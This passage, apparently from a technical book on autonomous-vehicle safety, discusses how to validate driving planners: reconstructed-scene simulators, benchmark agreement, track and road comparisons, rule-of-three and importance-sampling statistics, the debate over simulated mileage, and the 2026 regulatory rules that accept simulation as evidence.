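An end-to-end system needs camera images, which a planner-only simulator does not provide. *HUGSIM* (2024) creates them from recordings of real drives using 3D Gaussian splatting. A program represents the scene as many soft, coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered images match the recorded ones. It can then render the scene from positions the original car never occupied, so when the tested system steers left, the next images show the view from further left. *HUGSIM* offers more than 400 scenarios built from over 70 recordings. NVIDIA's open-source simulator AlpaSim also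 rebuilds recorded scenes.

NVIDIA points out that the original recording limits what these simulators can show. *HUGSIM* describes rendering from viewpoints beyond the recorded ones as a challenge, so results warrant more caution when the car is far from the original route.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a simulator that generates images with a neural network instead of reconstructing them from a recording. Its developers measured the effect of the images by replacing AlpaSim's image source while keeping the traffic, physics and starting positions the same, and they repeated this with several types of driving policy. This is a good way to isolate the effect of rendering, but it doesn't compare either kind of simulated image with the road.

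*Cam2Sim* (2026) compared simulation with real driving by running the same driving system three times each in the real world, in an ordinary simulator and in a simulator with rebuilt images. With the rebuilt images, the system followed a path closer to the real one and steered more steadily than it did with ordinary simulated images. These results are promising but preliminary because there were so few runs.

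Simulators of this kind do not always give matching results. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey, another benchmark with rebuilt scenes. Lao Siji is also the name of their own model, which they made by further training openpilot, an existing driver-assistance system, in AlpaSim.

| Model | AlpaSim (0–1) | HUGSIM (0–1) | Odyssey (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
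| Lao Siji | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |
| garage | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| openpilot | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |
| DrivoR | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| UniAD | 0.119 | 0.327 | 4.6 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 0.21 between AlpaSim and HUGSIM, 0.71 between AlpaSim and Odyssey, and 0.64 between HUGSIM and Odyssey. These figures are rough because they cover only seven models, and small differences in score can change them. The top three models on HUGSIM, for example, are only 0.004 apart, well within the margin of error. Gao, Liu and colleagues compared the benchmarks without calculating rank correlations, partly because two of the models had trained in AlpaSim.

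That training explains much of the disagreement. Lao Siji and garage lead AlpaSim by a wide margin, but WA-JEPA, which had never trained there, matches them on HUGSIM. The scoring rules also differ. AlpaSim gives zero for an at-fault collision, leaving the road or straying at least 4 metres sideways from the route corridor. Otherwise, it gives full marks for covering 80 per cent of the human driver's distance. A car that swerves widely to avoid a crash may score zero even if the swerve would have been safe. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) explains that HUGSIM multiplies the share of the route completed by an average score for safety and comfort. Openpilot had few collisions on HUGSIM, but its score was low because it often stalled and completed only 22 per cent of the route on average.

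The types of failure are more informative than the ranks. In AlpaSim, models that had not trained in closed loop left the road or the route 2.5 to 3.8 times as often as they hit something in front. For Lao Siji and garage, the two failures were about equally common. A low score can therefore reflect a model's unfamiliarity with the simulator as well as bad driving.

Lao Siji's main weakness, turning, appeared in two simulators. Left turns were its worst type of scene in AlpaSim. On HUGSIM it did better than the other two leading models on routes without turns or bends, but had more trouble staying on the road in turns. This agreement is better evidence of a real fault than either simulator's overall score, although road tests could still show otherwise.

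A planner's lead is also more convincing when it holds in several simulators. In *Argus*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) tested their larger model on AlpaSim, HUGSIM, Odyssey and a set of safety-critical scenes, and it beat every planner they compared it with on all four. Their smaller model also beat those planners in nearly every test, but not on Odyssey when the other traffic reacted.

### Repeating simulated tests on a track

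Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked individual simulated results with a real car. They described a scenario and its safety requirement in a formal language, and a program generated 1,294 variations and ran them in simulation. They then repeated seven of these variations, including safe and unsafe cases, in 23 runs on a test track.

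| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe | 15 | 1 | 14 |

The track runs were unsafe in 62.5 per cent of the cases where the simulation had predicted danger, and safe in 93.3 per cent of those where it had predicted safety. The simulator was useful for finding cases worth testing, since it had predicted five of the six unsafe runs. The three false alarms used some track time, but the one unsafe run that the simulation had classed as safe is more worrying.

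The exact 95 per cent intervals are wide, at 24 to 91 per cent for the unsafe cases and 68 to 99.8 per cent for the safe ones. They should be even wider, because they treat repeated runs of seven cases as 23 independent tests. Testers should report the two percentages separately, because an overall agreement rate also depends on which cases they chose. With the same two percentages, simulation and track would agree in 78 per cent of runs if half the cases were safe in simulation, and in 90 per cent if nine tenths were.

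### From nuPlan to Las Vegas

Tomov and colleagues compared planners in simulation and then on public roads. They tested seven planners on 7,051 nuPlan scenarios and dropped three that had more collisions or left the road more often. The remaining four all had a collision rate of about 1 per cent, so the team needed a harder set of 134 sudden cut-ins to distinguish them. They then tested the four in 717 simulations of the complete driving system and in real cars with a safety driver.

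DriveIRL and DriveIRL-Safe choose the path that a network rates as most like human driving from a standard list. DriveIRL-Safe first removes paths that seem likely to cause a collision. TreeIRL uses the same kind of network, but a tree search proposes the paths. The fourth planner uses only the tree search. The takeover counts below are each planner's mileage divided by its published miles per takeover.

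| Planner | Collisions, cut-ins | Front collisions, full system | Road miles | Safety takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeIRL | 19% | 3% | 268.4 | 15 | 17.9 |
| Tree search alone | 31% | 4% | 115.8 | 15 | 7.7 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | 16% | 3% | 87.9 | 13 | 6.8 |
| DriveIRL | 34% | 5% | 64.3 | 45 | 1.4 |

The safety ranking from simulation only partly held on the road. DriveIRL was the worst in both simulations and on the road. TreeIRL was clearly the best on the road, but in simulation it was level with DriveIRL-Safe or slightly behind it. DriveIRL-Safe and the tree search had such similar takeover rates on the road that their order could easily be due to chance. TreeIRL's lead over the tree search is more convincing, since a difference that large would occur only about 3 per cent of the time if the two had equal rates and takeovers were independent.

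From simulation to the road, the size of the differences between planners changed far more than their ranking. DriveIRL had less than twice as many front collisions as TreeIRL in the full-system simulation, but it needed takeovers about 12 times as often on the road. Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL's safety as about two orders of magnitude better than DriveIRL's. This fits the takeovers made to avoid hitting the car ahead (none in 268 miles for TreeIRL, 25 in 64 miles for DriveIRL), but not the 12-fold difference in takeovers overall.

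Part of the change arises because the simulations and road tests measured different things. Safety drivers take over when they think a crash is possible, but when Tomov and colleagues simulated what would have happened without the takeovers, they found that a substantial number had not prevented a collision. A takeover can still indicate bad driving, but it also partly reflects the safety driver's confidence. The planners also drove unequal distances, and the simulations used scenes chosen for difficulty, while the road tests included ordinary traffic.

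The comfort ranking partly reversed on the road. DriveIRL tapped its brakes less often than TreeIRL in simulation (0.18 taps per run against 0.22) but more often on the road (once every 0.43 miles against once every 1.11 miles). Tomov and colleagues think that sudden braking during takeovers was the main reason. DriveIRL still did better on one automatic measure, with a single episode of mildly uncomfortable braking in 64 miles, compared with about one every 16 miles for TreeIRL.

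This is the most direct evidence that simulation can identify a poor tree-search or path-selection planner before it reaches the road. It is weak evidence about Kurzer and colleagues' planner, because TreeIRL controls only speed along a lane and does not choose when to overtake or merge.

### A validation procedure

A tester could check the 2018 bottleneck result on a track, using a soft, remotely controlled dummy car as the oncoming vehicle. The tests should cover speeds at which the simulated planner clearly goes first, speeds at which it clearly waits, and several speeds between 10 and 14 m/s, where small errors matter most. Before testing on the track, the tester should write down the expected decision, the expected gap between the cars, and how large a difference would count as disagreement.

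Each case needs several runs because the search and the real car vary from run to run. If 59 runs classed as safe in simulation are all safe on the track, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of such runs are unsafe. This assumes the runs are independent and chosen at random from the cases of interest, so 59 repeats of one easy case would not be enough.

The car should record its actual speed, position, perception output and computing delay. When the track and simulation results differ, the tester can put these measurements into the simulator one at a time. If adding the real delay reproduces the unsafe run, for example, delay is the probable cause. If none of the measurements reproduces it, the simulator is missing something else. The tester needs to check any corrections against new track cases, since the simulator will naturally fit the runs used to correct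 it.

To compare planners on the road, the tester should alternate them on the same routes at similar times of day, without telling the safety driver which one is active. The tester should record the same measures in simulation and on the road, such as the smallest time gap and the hardest braking. The tester should also count takeovers separately and rerun each one in simulation to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over.

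The comparison should cover rankings and types of failure as well as averages. Suppose a planner fails 10 per cent of its runs both in simulation and on the track, but in simulation it waits too long and on the track it pulls out in front of the oncoming car. The averages agree, but the simulation has not reproduced the dangerous fault. The tester should report false alarms and missed failures separately, and list any two planners that rank in a different order on the track than in simulation.

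Yang and colleagues note that published road tests are hard to compare because their vehicles, sensors, scenarios and measures differ. The result should therefore be reported with its test conditions, which for the bottleneck would include the car and software version, the road width, the weather, the range of oncoming speeds and the fact that the oncoming car never braked or accelerated. Agreement under those conditions would support using the simulator for similar bottlenecks, but the double merge would need its own track test.

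## Deciding what simulation can support in a safety claim

A developer might use simulation results to claim that a planner passed a particular set of tests, that it fails in a certain share of simulated drives, or that it is safe enough for the road. Test records are enough to support a claim that the planner passed. To state a failure rate, the developer also has to say which drives the rate covers and sample enough of them. To claim that the planner is safe enough for the road, the developer needs evidence that the simulated drives resemble real ones and occur in realistic proportions, and someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

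"No collisions in 1,000 scenarios" is only a test result, but readers can easily mistake it for a failure rate of zero or proof that the car is safe.

### How much a perfect result can show

Suppose a planner fails in a share $p$ of all scenarios of some kind, and a tester draws $n$ of them independently. The chance that the planner passes them all is $(1-p)^n$. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect result is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

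$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step replaces $\ln(1-p)$ with $-p$, which is accurate when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 scenarios without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. After 59 such scenarios, the limit is about 5 per cent, which is why the track test of the bottleneck needed 59 safe runs.

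The rule also applies to published results. In 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, the GigaFlow policy had no collisions that its developers judged to be its fault. If one accepts their judgement, its at-fault rate in similar scenarios is probably below 0.27 per cent.

The scenarios must be a random sample of the kind the claim covers, and the developer must not have tuned the planner on them. A developer who changes the planner after every failure and reruns the same 1,000 scenarios may eventually reach zero failures with a planner that still fails often in other scenarios. The final version must then be tested on 1,000 new scenarios.

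A failure rate of 0.3 per cent is high by the standards of ordinary driving. If each scenario lasts 10 seconds and the car averages 10 m/s, 1,000 scenarios cover 100 kilometres (62 miles). Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of everyday traffic, passing all of them would be compatible with a failure every 21 miles. US drivers have a reported crash about once every 530,000 miles.

### From scenarios to miles

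*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to road tests, counting each mile as a trial. It used US figures for 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The table adds the corresponding results for injuries and crashes. It assumes a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
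|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 65 days |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days |

These distances are minimums because they assume the event never happens. A single death during the test would raise the first figure to about 435 million miles.

Measuring a rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a death rate to within 20 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, a tester must observe about $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$ deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would need more miles because deaths would be rarer.

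The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes during the test. Lorenzo Strigini emphasised this in a December 2025 discussion, quoted by Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He also agreed that proving an acceptable level of safety through accident-free driving alone takes a long time. Developers update their software often, and strictly speaking each update starts a new test. Miles driven by the old version still provide some evidence, but how much depends on what changed.

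When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles, too few to compare injuries with human driving. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since analysed over 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026 (Waymo, 2026). It found 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury. Both comparisons include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault.

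At the 2013 average death rate, 220 million miles of human driving would result in only about 2.4 deaths, too few to usefully compare deaths alone. The injury figures are strong evidence about the complete driving system in the places where it operates, although they come from the company itself. They provide little evidence about any particular planner, because better sensors or a more cautious choice of routes could equally explain a change in injuries.

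### Why average return can hide rare crashes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain why comparing average returns, with a large penalty for each crash, is no substitute for counting crashes. Suppose an ordinary overtaking attempt earns a return between −1 and 1, and a crash, which happens with probability $p$, earns $-r$. Crashes then lower the average return by only $pr$. If $p$ is much smaller than $1/r$, a planner can gain more from completing extra overtakes than it loses by crashing.

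In the following example, a completed overtake earns 1 and staying behind the slow car earns 0.

| Planner | Overtakes completed | Crashes | Average return, crash costs 100 | Average return, crash costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Careful | 90% | None | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With a penalty of 100, the bold planner looks better. The penalty has to exceed 900 before the careful planner comes out ahead.

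Raising the penalty also makes a few rare crashes dominate the average return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the variance of the return grows roughly as $pr^2$. For the bold planner with a penalty of 1,000, this gives a variance of about 100 and a standard deviation of 10, a thousand times the 0.01 difference between the planners. Detecting that difference with 80 per cent power would take about 8 million drives. In a test of 1,000 drives, the bold planner has a 90 per cent chance of never crashing. Its average return would then be about 0.99, and it would look clearly better.

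Crashes on real roads have to be much rarer than one in 10,000 manoeuvres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a target of one in a billion, which would require a crash penalty of far more than a billion. At that rate, training would also need about a billion drives, on average, to produce a single crash.

They concluded that a planner should not learn safety from the average return. In their design, a learned policy decides what the car should try to do, such as which cars to give way to. A separate program with no learned parts then looks for a path that achieves this without leaving the road or coming close to another car. But the program checks the path against predictions of where the other cars will be, so it can guarantee safety only if those predictions are right.

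Waymo's current cars have a similar division. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), an independent onboard layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Unlike the 2016 program, this layer is itself based on AI.

Kurzer and colleagues averaged their double merge results over 30 runs. Even if no run had ended in a crash, the true crash rate could have been as high as 9.5 per cent. The averages therefore cannot show that either the flat or the hierarchical search is safe.

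### Importance sampling

Testers can measure rare failures with far fewer drives by making dangerous situations more common in the simulator and then correcting for having done so. This is importance sampling. Let $x$ describe everything that the traffic does in a drive, $p(x)$ the probability of that traffic on the road, and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. $I(x)$ is 1 if the planner crashes and 0 otherwise. The estimated crash rate after $n$ drives sampled from $q$ is

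$$\hat{P}(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Each crash in the test is weighted by how common its situation is on the road divided by how common it is in the test. If a situation is 1,000 times as common in the test as on the road, each crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Suppose that a car ahead brakes sharply in one merge out of 10,000. The planner crashes in a tenth of those merges and never in any others, so its true crash rate is one in 100,000. The tester doesn't know this rate and makes the car brake sharply in half of 2,000 simulated merges. The planner crashes in about 100 of them, a raw crash rate of 5 per cent. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

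$$\frac{100 \times 0.0002}{2{,}000} = 0.00001$$

which is the correct rate. The standard error is about 10 per cent of the estimate. Reaching the same precision with ordinary traffic would take about 10 million merges.

The estimate is correct on average only if every situation that can cause a crash has some chance of appearing in the test. If the planner crashes when a motorcycle passes between lanes, but the tester never simulates that, the estimate leaves those crashes out.

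### Faster testing with trained traffic

Choosing $q$ by hand is practical for one braking car but not for a long drive among many cars. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose $q$. The surrounding cars mostly drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network raises the probability that one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The network is trained to make the estimated crash rate as precise as possible, unlike the adversaries in the earlier chapters on stress testing, which were designed only to cause failures.

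Training such a network is difficult because hardly anything dangerous happens in most drives. Feng and colleagues removed all the moments when a crash was not imminent and joined the remaining ones together. They tested this on the simpler task of making a car crash as often as possible, removing 99.3 per cent of time steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause more crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

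The main test measured how many drives each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence. Direct testing needs about $(1.645/0.3)^2 = 30$ crashes to do this. One simulated driving model had a rate of 1.58 crashes per 10 million drives of 400 metres, so testing it directly would have needed 190 million drives.

| Test | Direct testing | With trained traffic | Speed-up |
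|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million drives | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the track tests, a real car running Autoware drove among virtual cars.

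On the two-lane motorway, the planner crashed in 0.32 per cent of drives with the trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash matched those from 234 million ordinary simulated drives, within the precision of the test. This is strong evidence that the method gives the right answer for the simulator. Nobody could repeat the track tests 25 million times to check them in the same way, so the larger speed-ups depend more on the theory.

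The simulation result for the two-lane motorway works out at 0.64 crashes per million miles, a third of the US rate of 1.9. This does not show that the simulated model is three times as safe as a human driver, because the simulation covered a stretch of motorway with no pedestrians, junctions or bad weather, while the US figure covers all roads.

### The frequency model

Estimates from importance sampling, including those of Feng and colleagues, depend on a correct model of how often each situation occurs. If cars in the merge example actually brake sharply in one merge out of 1,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and more simulated drives would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

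Feng and colleagues built their simulated traffic from large collections of recorded driving, and argue that results from it can therefore represent real-world safety. This argument is a reasonable starting point for common manoeuvres such as lane changes, but it is much less certain for the rare combinations that cause crashes, because even a large collection may contain few or none of them. Their model also varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road. They suggest adding conditions such as weather, which would require recordings that include those conditions.

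The right frequencies also depend on the planner. A planner that leaves large gaps may have more cars cut in front of it than the human drivers in the recordings did, so the tester may need to update the model with data from the planner's own road tests.

### The dispute over simulated miles

Simulated mileage can make the statistical evidence for safety look overwhelming. Under the rule of three, 10 billion simulated miles without a death would put the death rate below 0.03 per 100 million miles, about 36 times lower than the human rate. The calculation is correct for the simulator, but it doesn't establish the car's death rate on the road.

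Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the 2007 Turing Award, does not accept a US company's claim of 10 to 11 billion accident-free simulated miles as proof of safety. He called the claim technically meaningless in an October 2026 interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (肖, 2026, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*). He argued that a developer would have to link the simulated miles to real ones and state the weather, road conditions and vehicle set-up.

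Sifakis's more fundamental objection is that nobody has a theory of *coverage* for automated driving, meaning a way to show that the tests include every kind of dangerous situation. Conventional software has well-established coverage criteria. For example, a tester can check that the tests run every branch of a program, because the program is a finite list of instructions. Traffic has no comparable list. Sifakis estimates that a car performs about 15 different manoeuvres. A tester can check each one separately, but also has to check them in combination. Fifteen manoeuvres make 225 possible sequences of two and 3,375 of three, before anything else in the scene varies.

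The bottleneck test shows how much a coverage figure depends on which conditions the testers choose to vary. If they vary only the oncoming car's speed, in steps of 1 m/s from 5 to 17, then 13 runs give complete coverage. If they also include five starting distances, three road widths and four behaviours for the oncoming driver, there are 780 combinations, and the same 13 runs cover 1.7 per cent of them. Testing all 780 would still not cover a cyclist behind the parked car, because none of the combinations includes one.

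Sifakis is right that mileage alone proves nothing about the road. His demand for a theory of coverage applies more strongly to simulation than to road data. Real traffic produces situations at their true frequencies, including ones that nobody thought of, so a crash rate can be measured on the road without listing them. A simulator can produce only what its traffic model allows. However, no statistical claim requires proof that the tests include every dangerous situation. A developer can tolerate gaps in coverage if there is evidence that the missing situations are rare enough, and that evidence has to come from the road. Sifakis has a commercial connection to the industry, as he advises Caocao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that is developing robotaxis.

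Waymo argues for simulation mainly as a way to find problems. Its cars drive millions of miles a week, and the company reports tens of billions of simulated miles. It considers simulation essential because no fleet can meet every unusual situation on the road, and some, such as a car cutting across three motorway lanes, are hard to stage in real life. The simulated traffic reacts to the car, and a separate AI system looks for bad driving in both simulated and real miles. The company cites its road record, not its simulated mileage, as confirmation that the approach works.

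These positions are closer than they appear. A billion simulated miles can reveal thousands of faults for engineers to correct, which is useful even if the miles are a poor sample of real traffic. But a developer who presents the absence of faults in simulation as a crash rate for real roads is being misleading.

Simulation can also miss faults that appear as soon as the car is on the road. When Tomov and colleagues paired their planner with Lab2Car, the car tapped its brakes on the road, a fault that simulation had largely missed. More simulated miles with the same timing would probably not have helped. This fault caused only unnecessary braking, but simulation could miss a dangerous one in the same way.

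### Comparing the planner with a simulated human

Simulation can support the narrower claim that the planner avoids collisions at least as well as a competent driver would in the same situation. This requires a model of that driver, and Waymo (2026), with researchers at TU Delft, has developed one called ReD (Reference Driver). An earlier Waymo model, NIEON, represented an unimpaired driver watching the road and focused on when that driver might react, but ReD also models what the driver does next.

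The simulated driver estimates what other road users intend. It updates these estimates as the situation develops and registers surprise when something unexpected happens. It then chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. It can also slow down early to avoid a conflict. The model runs without human annotation, so testers could apply it to thousands of scenarios.

A reference driver such as ReD would help to judge the double-merge attack in which the other car brakes for 4 seconds before changing lanes, because it would estimate what a careful driver could have done without hindsight. The estimate depends on the model's accuracy, and Waymo helped to build this standard for judging its own cars. But the company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so other researchers can test the model against human behaviour.

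A planner can respond better than the reference driver in every conflict and still crash more often overall, because it may get into more conflicts. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), which compares Waymo's system with NIEON in reconstructed fatal collisions, distinguishes avoiding conflicts from responding to them. Suppose human drivers get into 10 conflicts per million miles and crash in 20 per cent of them, while a planner gets into 30 and crashes in 10 per cent. The planner has three crashes per million miles and the humans have two. Tests that start when the conflict begins would show the planner's better response but not how much more often it gets into conflicts.

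### What regulators ask of simulation

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which accept simulation as evidence of safety but not as sufficient evidence on its own. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that manufacturers must demonstrate its safety through simulation, track tests and road trials. Their simulation tools must meet credibility criteria, and manufacturers must keep monitoring the cars after launch.

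The rules are built around a *safety case*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on sale. The draft set no single performance figure for every vehicle to meet. For the bottleneck manoeuvre, part of a safety case might look like this:

| Statement | Evidence | Possible weakness |
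|---|---|---|
| The planner waits when it cannot go first safely | Simulated runs over a range of oncoming speeds | The oncoming car never accelerates |
| The simulator predicts what the real car will do | Track runs, with predictions written down beforehand | The chosen cases are too easy |
| The tests match the bottlenecks on the car's routes | Road recordings | The recordings come from one city |
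| The manufacturer will notice remaining problems | Monitoring after launch | Near misses go unrecorded |

Simulation is the main evidence for only the first statement, and the argument fails if any of the others is wrong.

A regulator also has to decide whether to trust the simulator. A proposed amendment of June 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain. *面向自动驾驶产品准入的仿真可信度评估体系* (张, 吕 and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing simulators for vehicle approval in four parts: management, analysis, verification and validation. In simulation work generally, verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that the results match reality, so a simulator that models a car's brakes wrongly can still pass verification.

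Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* interprets UN Regulation No. 185, which takes effect in January 2027, as requiring evidence of coverage before a vehicle can be certified. Foretellix sells tools for measuring coverage, so it benefits from this interpretation. Even if the interpretation is correct, a manufacturer can measure coverage of a declared list of situations without the theory Sifakis wants, which would show that the list is complete.

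The European Union already had rules of this kind in Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles. The regulation includes criteria for judging whether a manufacturer has addressed the relevant scenarios and risks, and for assessing results from virtual toolchains. It also requires manufacturers to report data from vehicles in use.

China's first mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers systems that drive themselves under certain conditions, whether or not a person must be ready to take over. These systems must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. Manufacturers must test them in simulation, on a proving ground and on the road. Authorities then review the company's safety management and audit its safety documents,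 and a third party runs confirmatory tests of all three kinds. This independent testing makes it harder for a manufacturer to choose only scenarios that suit its planner. Sifakis prefers such compliance testing to the US practice of letting companies publish their own statistics, though he accepts that compliance testing may slow development.

### A defensible claim for the 2018 planner

The published results of Kurzer and colleagues support a claim along these lines:

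In simulations that supplied exact positions and speeds, the planner found two different ways of overtaking in one arrangement of three cars. In one double merge, it achieved a higher average return than flat search when both ran the same number of iterations, above about 100. In the published bottleneck runs, where oncoming cars held a constant speed between 5 and 17 m/s, it let fast cars pass and went ahead of slow ones.

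This describes the tests without giving a failure rate, which the published results do not include. To state a rate, a tester could fix the version of the planner and run 1,000 new bottleneck drives, choosing the oncoming speed at random each time. If there were no collisions, the tester could add:

> With 95 per cent confidence, this version collides in fewer than 0.3 per cent of bottleneck drives in this simulator, when the oncoming car holds a constant speed and all speeds from 5 to 17 m/s are equally likely.

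With one collision in the 1,000 drives, the limit would be 0.47 per cent. Neither result would support an estimate of the crash rate at real bottlenecks, where oncoming drivers brake, accelerate and sometimes stop to let the other car through.
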